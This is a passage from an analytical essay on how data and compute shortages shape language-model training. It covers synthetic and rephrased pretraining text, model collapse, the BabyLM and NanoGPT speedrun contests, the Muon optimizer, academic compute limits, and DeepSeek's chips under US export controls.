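Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a second ensemble member is worth training when compute exceeds about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens available. For Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, that threshold would be 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, about 3,000 times the 5 × 10^25 FLOP that Villalobos and colleagues cite for the largest models of 2023. For the 460 billion tokens of free text in the Common Pile, it would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP, only four times the 2023 figure. Both thresholds are very rough,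 because the rule comes from experiments on at most 400 million tokens. They suggest that ensembling will not interest a laboratory with the whole web to train on, but could interest one legally restricted to free text. Even then, a fivefold saving in data would make 460 billion tokens only as useful as about 2.4 trillion, a sixth of what Llama 3 used.

Laboratories are more likely to run short of particular kinds of text, such as good mathematics, than of text in general. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies this kind of shortage, and the mathematics experiment is better evidence about it than the models trained from scratch. It is not publicly known whether any leading laboratory already trains this way.

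Nearly all of these methods are useless to a team with plenty of text and too few chips, because they would use thousands of times more compute to save text. Chinese laboratories under chip controls are in roughly that position.

A team working on a small language may have very little text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that, after filtering, one web collection contains only about 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. With so little text, even training methods that use far more compute per token are practical. The five-model ensemble's 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP would take a single H100 about four days at 40% of its peak speed, although searching for good settings would multiply that time. It would probably still be better to start by adapting a large multilingual model, and the mathematics experiment suggests that repeating the text and ensembling can improve an adapted model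 too.

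## Synthetic text as a replacement for human text

Instead of training on the same text repeatedly, a developer can use compute to generate synthetic text, which is text that a language model has written or rewritten. Developers had used synthetic text for years to train translation systems, through back-translation, and in 2023 they began to use it on a large scale for pre-training.

### Textbooks from a model

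In June 2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. Its developers thought most public code was poor teaching material, because it often depends on other files or only sets options. From 35 billion tokens of code, they kept about 6 billion and added just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote. They trained the model on this mixture for eight epochs, then fine-tuned it on 180 million tokens of synthetic exercises. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. StarCoder, which had 12 times as many parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%.

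The textbooks contributed less than the title suggests. In a smaller model, filtering the code raised the score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. The exercises made the biggest difference, raising phi-1's score from 29% to 51%, but they had the same format as the test, in which the model completes a function from its description.

A model given the same request many times writes nearly the same textbook each time. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore varied the topics and the intended readers. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that Microsoft generated about 20 billion tokens from 20,000 topics to train phi-1.5, a general model, and that the only human-written training data was code.

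Later phi models went back to using web text as well. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, which its developers generated starting from passages in web pages, books and code. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) found that small errors in these passages could badly damage the text a model made from them. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, its teacher, on graduate-level science questions (56.1% to 50.6%) and competition mathematics (80.4% to 74.6%), but it scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o. Much of that gap probably comes from phi-4's size, since a Qwen model of the same size scored only 5.4%.

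### Rephrasing what people wrote

Rephrasing takes the facts from a human document, so the generator (the model that writes the synthetic text) needs to know much less. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral to rewrite web passages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They trained models on equal parts original and rephrased text. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 85 billion tokens of web text and its rephrasings averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.3% for the same model trained on 170 billion tokens of web text alone. Maini and colleagues estimate that rephrasing produces an equivalent model with a third of the training compute or a fifth of the data.

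They also say that rephrasing adds no new knowledge, but one of their results suggests it sometimes does. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where a model trained only on rephrasings scored 44.0%, compared with about 34% for training on ordinary web text. They suspect the generator corrected false claims as it rewrote them.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rephrasing to get more out of scarce, high-quality text for its trillion-parameter model. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how a language model rewrites each long document piece by piece, in varied styles and from different perspectives, and how a further step checks that the meaning is unchanged. Moonshot compared rephrasing with repeating the original text by training an early version of Kimi K2 on Wikipedia text.

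| Training text | Epochs | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rephrasings | 1 | 28.9% |

A single rephrasing, read ten times by the model, produced 3.6 points of the 5.2-point gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the rewritten text presents its facts, or from something the generator added, and less from variety. Moonshot rephrased each of its large collections at most twice, and also rewrote mathematical documents as something like study notes. The evidence for these gains comes from one factual test, and Moonshot lists factual errors and scaling to large datasets as unsolved problems.

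The Stanford group behind the "infinite compute" experiments made a stricter comparison in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026). They again gave a 300-million-parameter model 200 million tokens of web text, and first tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay to get as much as possible out of repetition. Then they had Llama 3.1 8B write 32 Wikipedia-style versions of every document. This lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, which they estimate is equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. The gains had nearly stopped by the 32nd version.

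Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the figure to 1.64. It reached 1.80 when the generator instead took the original and inserted explanations of how the next part follows from the text before it. Both methods also lowered the loss that an ensemble approaches as it gains members, so rephrasing and ensembling seem to help in different ways.

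### How much to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared web text, rephrased web text, synthetic textbooks and mixtures of these. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%.

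Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Textbooks also worked better as a smaller share of the mixture. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two-thirds stayed behind. The speed-up from adding rephrased text probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because the comparison used unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, and good filtering would provide some of that benefit anyway.

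*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compared rephrased text with well-filtered web text. The team mostly trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, and checked some results on models with up to 6.2 billion parameters. Turning pages into tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or lists of questions and answers worked better than paraphrasing them. Test scores were highest when 60% to 80% of the training text was synthetic.

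| Study | Model size | Best synthetic share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | up to 1.3 billion | 50% (chosen in advance) | about 3 times less training compute |
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | about 30% | 5 to 10 times faster |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 60–80% | average score of 16.8, up from 13.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 75–90% | worth 1.48 to 1.80 times the human text |

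These shares differ partly because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on many kinds of human text, which gets worse when a model is trained on too little human text. Niklaus and colleagues used test questions, which look more like tables and question lists than like ordinary web pages. They warn that some of their gain may come from matching the tests' format. Their synthetic text also made models worse at everyday common sense.

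The best share of synthetic text also depends on the alternative. Kang and colleagues could always add fresh human text, while Kim and colleagues could only repeat the text they had, so rephrased text was more useful by comparison.

Once a generator is competent, its size hardly matters. Kang and colleagues got better results from an 8-billion-parameter generator than from one with 3 billion, but no further improvement at 70 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found that about 1 billion was enough for most kinds of rephrasing. Varied output mattered more than following the requested format. A Qwen generator followed the format perfectly, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 was less consistent, giving a complete solution for only 68% of a sample of mathematics problems, but it produced better training text.

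*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text that its developers generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH, with no human text, came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, but was well behind on tests of broad web knowledge. It trained on about 160 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Qwen3's 36 trillion. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on a 2025 release of SYNTH, it scored 10.0, against 13.8 for one trained on filtered web text. The two studies used different tests and amounts of training, so it is still unclear whether small models can do without human text. For general models, most of the evidence favours keeping human text in the training data.

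### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic text comes from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who circulated it in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and observed a decline they called model collapse. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the output became repetitive and then nonsensical.

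*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a steady loss of information about the real data. Suppose that one phrase in a million is the name of some village, and that each generation trains on a million phrases from the previous model. The chance that the sample leaves the village out is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the village will never appear in its output or in that of any later model. Frequent phrases take much longer to disappear.

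This experiment replaces the training data in every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the human text and all earlier synthetic text, and added each new batch to the pile. Collapse no longer occurred. The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, where a model fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to noisy data. If one round of fitting adds an error of v, then after n rounds the total is

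- replacing the data: n·v
- accumulating the data: at most v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The nth batch is 1/n of the accumulated data, so its effect on the fit shrinks by a factor of n and its squared error by a factor of n². The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so synthetic data still does some harm here, but only up to a limit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies the same limit more generally, and calls the workflow that keeps the original data "arguably much more realistic".

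Accumulating synthetic text alongside human text is a more realistic condition than replacing the human text. Developers have no reason to delete the human text they already hold, and Common Crawl keeps its old crawls. Each rephrasing also starts from a human document, so a village mentioned in the source has a good chance of appearing in the copy. New crawls will contain more and more unlabelled model-written pages, but the accumulation result doesn't depend on telling them apart from human text. The replacement condition is a closer match for new topics, where there may be little human text to keep.

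Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues are still more pessimistic. They argued in 2024 that unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that more data eventually stops helping. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) replies that a fixed share of human data is enough to avoid runaway error but isn't necessary, because error also stays bounded when synthetic data is added to human data over time, even though the human share then falls towards zero. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that enough real data in each generation prevents collapse, but that keeping later models very close to the first takes exponentially more real data than synthetic.

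Researchers disagree partly about how much damage counts as collapse. Kang and colleagues tested a single generation and found no deterioration from rephrased text, although their textbook mixtures showed some of the predicted pattern. These results are good evidence about current practice but provide little evidence about what would happen by the tenth generation.

### What the generator costs

A generator with G parameters needs about 2G FLOP for every token it reads or writes, and training a model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token. If a rephrasing is as long as its source and the model trains on it once, generating it takes 4G/6N, or 2G/3N, times as much compute as training on it. For Maini and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter generator and 1.3-billion-parameter model, the ratio is 3.6. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so rephrasing its training text with the same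 generator would take only about 15% as much compute as training on the result.

In practice the result is even worse for the small model, because generation uses chips less efficiently than training does. Maini and colleagues needed about 25,000 GPU-hours to generate 85 billion tokens. They say that training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 6,000 GPU-hours, though the training speed they report implies nearly 11,000. If training took two thirds fewer GPU-hours, it would take four to seven such models to save as many as generation used.

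Synthetic text now takes far fewer GPU-hours to generate. The REWIRE project used a 70-billion-parameter model and about 352,000 GPU-hours to generate 400 billion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues later generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model and newer chips.

*RePro* (2025) compares two models at equal total compute. One trained on rephrased text. The other used the compute saved by not rephrasing to train for longer, on 115 billion tokens drawn from the best 29 billion in the same pool. The model trained on rephrased text did better in all five groups of tests. Rephrasing can therefore be a better use of compute than longer training, provided somebody else has already trained the generator.

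That condition matters most for claims about saving human text. Llama 3.1 8B, the generator in the megadoc experiments, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the 200 million to which Kim and colleagues limited their own model. Llama's training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Anyone who can download Llama can get the 1.8-fold saving, but it doesn't show that 200 million tokens would be enough without such a model.

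Kim and colleagues give three reasons to think the gain is more than distillation from a stronger model. The gain grew when they made the student model five times larger. In computer vision, simple alterations such as blurring a training picture help models of almost every size, and rephrasing may work similarly. Earlier work also found that Llama 3.1 8B could improve on a factual task by training on its own rephrasings. A leading laboratory could therefore use its own previous model to generate the text. Others have to use another developer's model, which can be contentious, as in the dispute over Chinese companies' use of US models' outputs.

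### Better text or more text

The phi models are a poor example of a response to scarcity. Gunasekar and colleagues discarded more than four fifths of the code they had, and wanted better text and lower training costs. Abdin and colleagues reject the description of synthetic text as "a cheap substitute for organic data". One reason they give is that a model writes its solution to a mathematics problem in an order that another model can follow. A person's solution may begin with the answer, which a model can hardly predict before doing the work.

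Kimi K2 is the clearest case of scarcity motivating the use of synthetic text. Its developers cite the limited supply of high-quality human text, and they describe rephrasing factual knowledge and mathematics, two kinds of text for which good material is limited. Maini and colleagues cite both the coming shortage of good text and the cost of training. *It's All Training* mentions site owners who block crawlers, but also the lack of explicit reasoning in web pages, which would be a problem however many pages there were.

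The timing suggests that the availability of models that could generate text mattered at least as much as the shortage of human text. In 2023 developers had not come close to using all the text on the web, but for the first time they could buy fluent text from a model very cheaply. Better text is also useful to everyone, which helps explain why the method spread so quickly. Niklaus and colleagues report that the Nemotron-CC project rephrased two trillion tokens, and *It's All Training* lists Nvidia, MiniMax and Moonshot among the developers whose recent models rely on some form of rephrasing.

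Rephrasing so far looks like a modest remedy for the shortage of text. Nobody has shown that the 1.8-fold saving holds for the largest models. If it did, and demand for text kept growing 2.4-fold a year, rephrasing would postpone the exhaustion of web text by about eight months.

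## Research on a small fixed budget: contests and university laboratories

A contest can impose a shortage through its rules. Every entrant faces the same limit from the same day, and the leaderboard includes entries that did badly. But entrants choose to take part, and nobody runs the same contest without the limit for comparison. Contests are therefore better evidence of how researchers respond to scarcity than of whether it makes them more productive.

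### A child's supply of words

BabyLM, an annual contest since 2023, has entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in its Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers estimate that the language model Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. They want to understand how children learn from so few words, and to draw attention to pre-training problems that a university can afford to work on.

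The first round drew 162 models from 31 participants, all from universities or independent research institutions. ELC-BERT, from the University of Oslo, won both tracks. It is a version of BERT in which each layer can draw on the outputs of all the earlier layers, not just the one before it. The table gives scores from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, and its supplement does the same for questions and dialogue. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. MSGS tests whether a model learns a grammatical or a superficial rule from examples, such as whether the word "the" appears in the case of a superficial rule.

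| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Best baseline (OPT-125M) | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

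ELC-BERT beat Llama 2 only because of MSGS. That test counts for 20% of the total, so ELC-BERT's lead of 0.21 on it adds 0.042, more than its overall lead of 0.03. The comparison also favoured the small models on GLUE, where they were fine-tuned and Llama 2 had only examples in its prompt. The organisers had removed test items with words that were rare in the 10-million-word corpus, too. The results are good evidence that 100 million words are enough to learn most of English grammar, but they provide little evidence about general knowledge, which is a large part of the reason for training on the other two trillion tokens.

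In 2024 the Oslo group won again with GPT-BERT, which trains one network both to fill in hidden words, like BERT, and to predict the next word, like GPT. But *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong relationship between an entry's training FLOP and its average score. The rules limited the number of words but not how many times a model could train on them, so entrants with more chips trained for more epochs. This gave well-equipped groups an advantage in a contest meant to help groups with fewer resources. Kim and colleagues later studied this substitution of compute for data deliberately.

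The organisers responded by limiting the total number of words a model reads, counting repeats, to 100 million in Strict-Small and a billion in Strict, which usually means ten epochs. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-BERT baseline of about 120 million parameters under this limit, on 1.6 billion tokens in total. By the 6ND rule, this takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than an hour on one H100 at 40% of peak speed.

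With the cap in place, Charpentier and colleagues no longer saw a strong relationship between compute and scores in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks. This is partly a direct result of the cap, which removed the easiest way to use more compute. The number of participants had also fallen to 15, which left few data points for estimating a relationship.

In that year's Strict track, the best language-task average among the contest entries was 58.4, from a diffusion model, while the best GPT-BERT baseline scored 63.0. In Strict-Small, a model that concentrated on hiding the words it found hardest to predict scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline. So the previous winner's design kept most of its advantage even without the long training runs, and other groups hardly improved on it in a year.

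The 2026 BabyLM rules keep the cap on how many times a model can repeat its training data. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that hundreds of repetitions are implausible as a model of childhood and unfair to groups with few chips. They decided against limiting compute itself, partly because counting FLOP might deter entrants and partly because the entries probably use less computation than a child's brain does. They concede that rich groups can still run more trial experiments before the final one.

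An AI system that does research by itself could extend that advantage much further. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report that their system, Qiushi Engine, led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September 2026 with a model it had developed autonomously, from reading the literature to running the experiments. Among other things, the system rewrote passages more compactly and used the words it saved to add more text. The model scored 42.25, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from outside the team and 37.38 for the GPT-2 baseline.

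The leading entries still scored close to chance on a test of common sense about everyday physical actions. Guessing gives 37.5, and the top ten entries that Yang and colleagues list scored between 36.08 and 40.68.

Entrants have found other substitutions. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a network with 12 million parameters that reuses its layers to do more computation with fewer parameters. The network scored 71.19 on BLiMP, against 65.23 for a GPT-2 baseline ten times its size, but its overall score was two points lower than the baseline's.

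No winning BabyLM design is known to have become part of a frontier model. One obstacle is that models this small cannot reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, which is how people use large ones. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than any entry may train on. A contest on 100 million words therefore selects methods without testing how they affect this ability, one of the most useful in larger models.

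### Racing to a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun does the opposite of BabyLM by fixing how good the model has to be and minimising the time taken to train it. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on FineWeb text falls to 3.28. They started from a program by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed close to that until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months.

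On 28 October 2026 the time fell to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than at the start. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the changes record by record, and the table shows a few of them.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit arithmetic in the output layer, with two smaller changes | 204.0 s | 188.5 s |
| A newer version of PyTorch, the standard training software | 178.0 s | 173.8 s |
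| FlashAttention 3, a faster attention program, with two smaller changes | 168.7 s | 163.9 s |
| Removing part of the first layer | 163.9 s | 163.0 s |
| Changing the batch size during training | 134.9 s | 132.2 s |
| N-gram hints | 39.9 s | 6.7 s |

Most of the records in 2025 improved on the previous record by less than 3%. They came from many small changes to the model, the arithmetic, the communication between chips and the settings.

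The last change, by Brunborg, gives the model retrieved hints based on n-grams (short runs of tokens), so it has less to learn. This improved the record by more than all the earlier changes since the start of 2025 combined. It may help a large model much less, though nobody has published a test at that scale. A small network trained for a few seconds spends much of that time learning which words commonly follow which, while a frontier model learns this early in its training.

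*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the FLOP used by successive record holders fell roughly in step with their run times, which suggests that the speedups came mostly from using less compute rather than from using the chips better. The estimates were made with AI coding tools and predate the n-gram record. Because the model's size was nearly fixed, using fewer FLOP mostly meant training on fewer tokens, so these contestants used less data as well as less compute.

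Karpathy has carried many of the speedrun's improvements into nanochat, a larger teaching project. Willison (2026) quotes his report that nanochat now beats the full GPT-2's score on a group of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs about $73. OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost roughly $43,000. Part of that 600-fold drop comes from hardware getting cheaper over seven years.

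At the same hourly price, Karpathy's 45-minute run costs $18, a three-minute run $1.20 and a 6.7-second run less than five cents. The contest lowered the cost of inventing, as described in the first section. Someone with an idea could test it within minutes against a baseline that many people had already tuned. This may have mattered more than the pressure to save time. The list of records omits every idea that failed, a weakness that BabyLM's leaderboard doesn't have.

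### The same code with the limit moved

The company Q Labs reversed the speedrun's constraints in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), which fixes the text at 100 million tokens and lets entrants use as much compute as they like. Within a few weeks, an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, totaling 18 billion parameters, matched the performance that a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

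Training all ten models in the ensemble for one pass over their 100 million tokens takes as much compute as training one of them on a billion fresh tokens. Each further pass adds compute, so the gain comes from substituting compute for data. Q Labs acknowledges taking its strong regularisation and ensembling from the Stanford experiments with unlimited compute.

Slowrun also has tracks with a time limit, including one that allows two hours on eight H100s. Q Labs notes that the approaches differ a lot between compute budgets. Because the people, starting code and training text are much the same across tracks, this is unusually clean evidence that the scarce input determines which methods researchers pursue.

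### Muon, from the speedrun to a trillion parameters

The speedrun's best-known product is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan introduced there in October 2024. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on a batch of text into changes to its parameters. The usual choice is AdamW, which sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. But most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and Muon updates each matrix as a whole. For a matrix W, it works like this:

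1. Compute the gradient G, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter in W.
2. Add G to a fading total of past gradients: M ← μM + G, where μ is typically 0.95.
3. Break M down as M = UΣVᵀ. U and V describe a set of directions, and Σ lists how strongly M acts in each. Setting every strength to 1 leaves O = UVᵀ.
4. Update the matrix: W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

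A few directions usually dominate M, so an ordinary update changes the matrix mostly along those. Muon's distinctive third step makes the change about equally large in all directions. The usual explanation for Muon's success is that the weak directions carry rare but useful information. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) stresses that this step changes the geometry of the update as well as its scale, so results about ordinary gradient descent do not automatically apply to Muon.

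Working out U and V exactly would be slow. Jordan instead scales M so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats one formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

This leaves the directions unchanged and replaces each strength s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round, 0.99 after two and 0.71 after five. A strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so two directions that started with a tenfold difference in strength finish almost equal. The strengths do not settle at exactly 1, but training doesn't seem to need that. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, the operation AI chips do fastest.

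Muon does not update every parameter. In the experiments in *MUON+* (2026), for example, AdamW updates the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, along with a few small components.

A trick that works on a model with 124 million parameters often fails on a large one. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, tested Muon on Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them for each token. *MuonAll* (2025) summarises the two changes Moonshot made for this test, which were to add weight decay and to adjust the size of the updates for different parameters. Moonshot then trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. It estimated that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.

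Moonshot later used Muon to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. At that size, some of the scores inside the attention layers grew too large, so Moonshot added a step that shrinks the weights responsible. The run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, around five million times as much as a three-minute speedrun, by the 6ND rule, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token.

Developers with many chips have tested Muon too. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that it matched or beat AdamW on two of Nvidia's Nemotron designs, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. Muon's advantage grew with the batch size, which is useful for spreading training over more chips. The result is weaker than Moonshot's factor of two, and the size of the gain probably depends on the batch size and on how well the AdamW baseline is tuned.

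Muon's extra arithmetic is also modest in principle. *Dion* (2025) discusses an estimate of 0.5% for a run the size of Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter version, though existing implementations add more than that because they repeat some of the work on several chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish which optimizers they use, so Muon's spread is visible only among the leading open models.

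Muon is the clearest case so far of a method that went from a tiny budget to very large models. It probably spread when BabyLM's designs did not because it saves compute, which every laboratory pays for. The case that scarcity produced it is weaker. The speedrun contest rewarded speed, and nobody in it was short of chips in the way that a Chinese laboratory or a small university is. Muon also closely resembles Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018, which takes nearly the same step once its running averages are removed. Google worked on this idea even though it had plenty of chips. The speedrun added a fast, simple version and a public demonstration that it worked.

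Muon has since returned to the small contests. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) used it to train its BabyLM entries, two of which ranked 53rd and 60th of 127 in the Strict-Small track. Both were only slightly ahead of the GPT-2 baseline, although one ranked eighth on grammar. The models also differed from the baseline in design, so their scores do not isolate Muon's contribution.

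### What academics do without chips

Entrants in a contest have agreed to work within its limit. Most academics have another way out, which is to choose a different subject.

Pre-training is sometimes possible on the few GPUs that Hao and colleagues found to be typical. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed academics about their hardware and then measured how long it would take to reproduce known models on it. Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion parameters, had originally taken three days to train on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal's team found that, with better hardware settings and the same training recipe, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, using about a third of the GPU time. But a student who needs 18 days for one run cannot try many ideas, and a model with a billion parameters was already far from the frontier.

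The history since 2012 suggests that a shortage of compute mostly pushed universities out. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It treats the success of deep learning in 2012 as an unexpected shock, much as Hanlon treats the blockade of the cotton ports. After 2012, large technology firms and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their presence at AI conferences, while lower-ranked universities lost ground.

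Ahmed and Wahed analyzed the papers' topics and attribute the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities to compute. The shock made compute, large datasets and people who knew how to train neural networks more valuable, and the big firms had more of all three. It did not make compute scarcer for universities in absolute terms. Compute is probably a large part of the explanation, but the study cannot completely separate its effect from those of data and expertise.

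*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* reports that many academics turned instead to pre-trained models that companies had released. This fits the small share of papers on pre-training that Hao and colleagues counted. Adapting or testing a finished model takes far less compute than building one.

Some academics responded to small budgets by developing methods that use hardware more efficiently. Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published the first version of FlashAttention in 2022. It computes the same result as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington published QLoRA, which stores a model's weights in four bits each and trains only a small set of added parameters. This makes it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

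QLoRA fits the scarcity explanation well, because a laboratory with hundreds of GPUs has little need to shrink a model to fit on one. FlashAttention fits less well, because it is useful to everyone who trains a language model, and companies adopted it quickly. Both are famous successes, and nobody has counted the academic attempts at efficiency that failed.

Scarcity seems to have moved some academics towards efficiency, and a larger number towards work that needs no big training run. The contests are very small compared with the thousands of conference papers in Chen and colleagues' sample.

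Moving to smaller experiments does not guarantee better evaluation and analysis. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* predicts that academics will play a smaller part in both building and scrutinising the most powerful models. A researcher with a few GPUs can test how a released model behaves, but usually cannot retrain it with one factor changed to find out why.

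## What DeepSeek built under chip controls

Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips, whereas entrants in a contest choose their limits. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Within a week, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. Many commentators took this as proof that scarcity leads to efficiency. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, so readers can work out where its savings came from and which of them were related to the controls.

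### The chips and the dates

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. High-Flyer bought its first large cluster before any chip controls existed.

| Date | US controls | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None on AI chips | High-Flyer builds a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s |
| October 2022 | First rules bar the A100 and the newer H100 | |
| 2023 | Nvidia sells China the H800 until new rules bar it in October | High-Flyer founds DeepSeek |
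| January–May 2024 | | Papers on its mixture-of-experts design and on V2, which adds latent attention |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory | V3, trained on 2,048 H800s |
| April 2025 | A licence rule stops sales of the H20 for some months | |
| September 2025 | | Sparse attention, in a trial version of V3.2 |
| June 2026 | | Report on V4 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to five more countries | |

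The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing the connections alone, which led to the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the H800, from the point of view of DeepSeek's engineers, as an H100 whose links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. It is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.

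After the United States barred the H800, Nvidia sold China the H20, which Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* describes as designed to stay below the new limit. The latest US rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips remotely in data centres abroad. It covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

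So V3's designers had chips as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic they needed, but they had too few of them, and the links between them were too slow. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek's network could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over 2,000.

### Four techniques in V3

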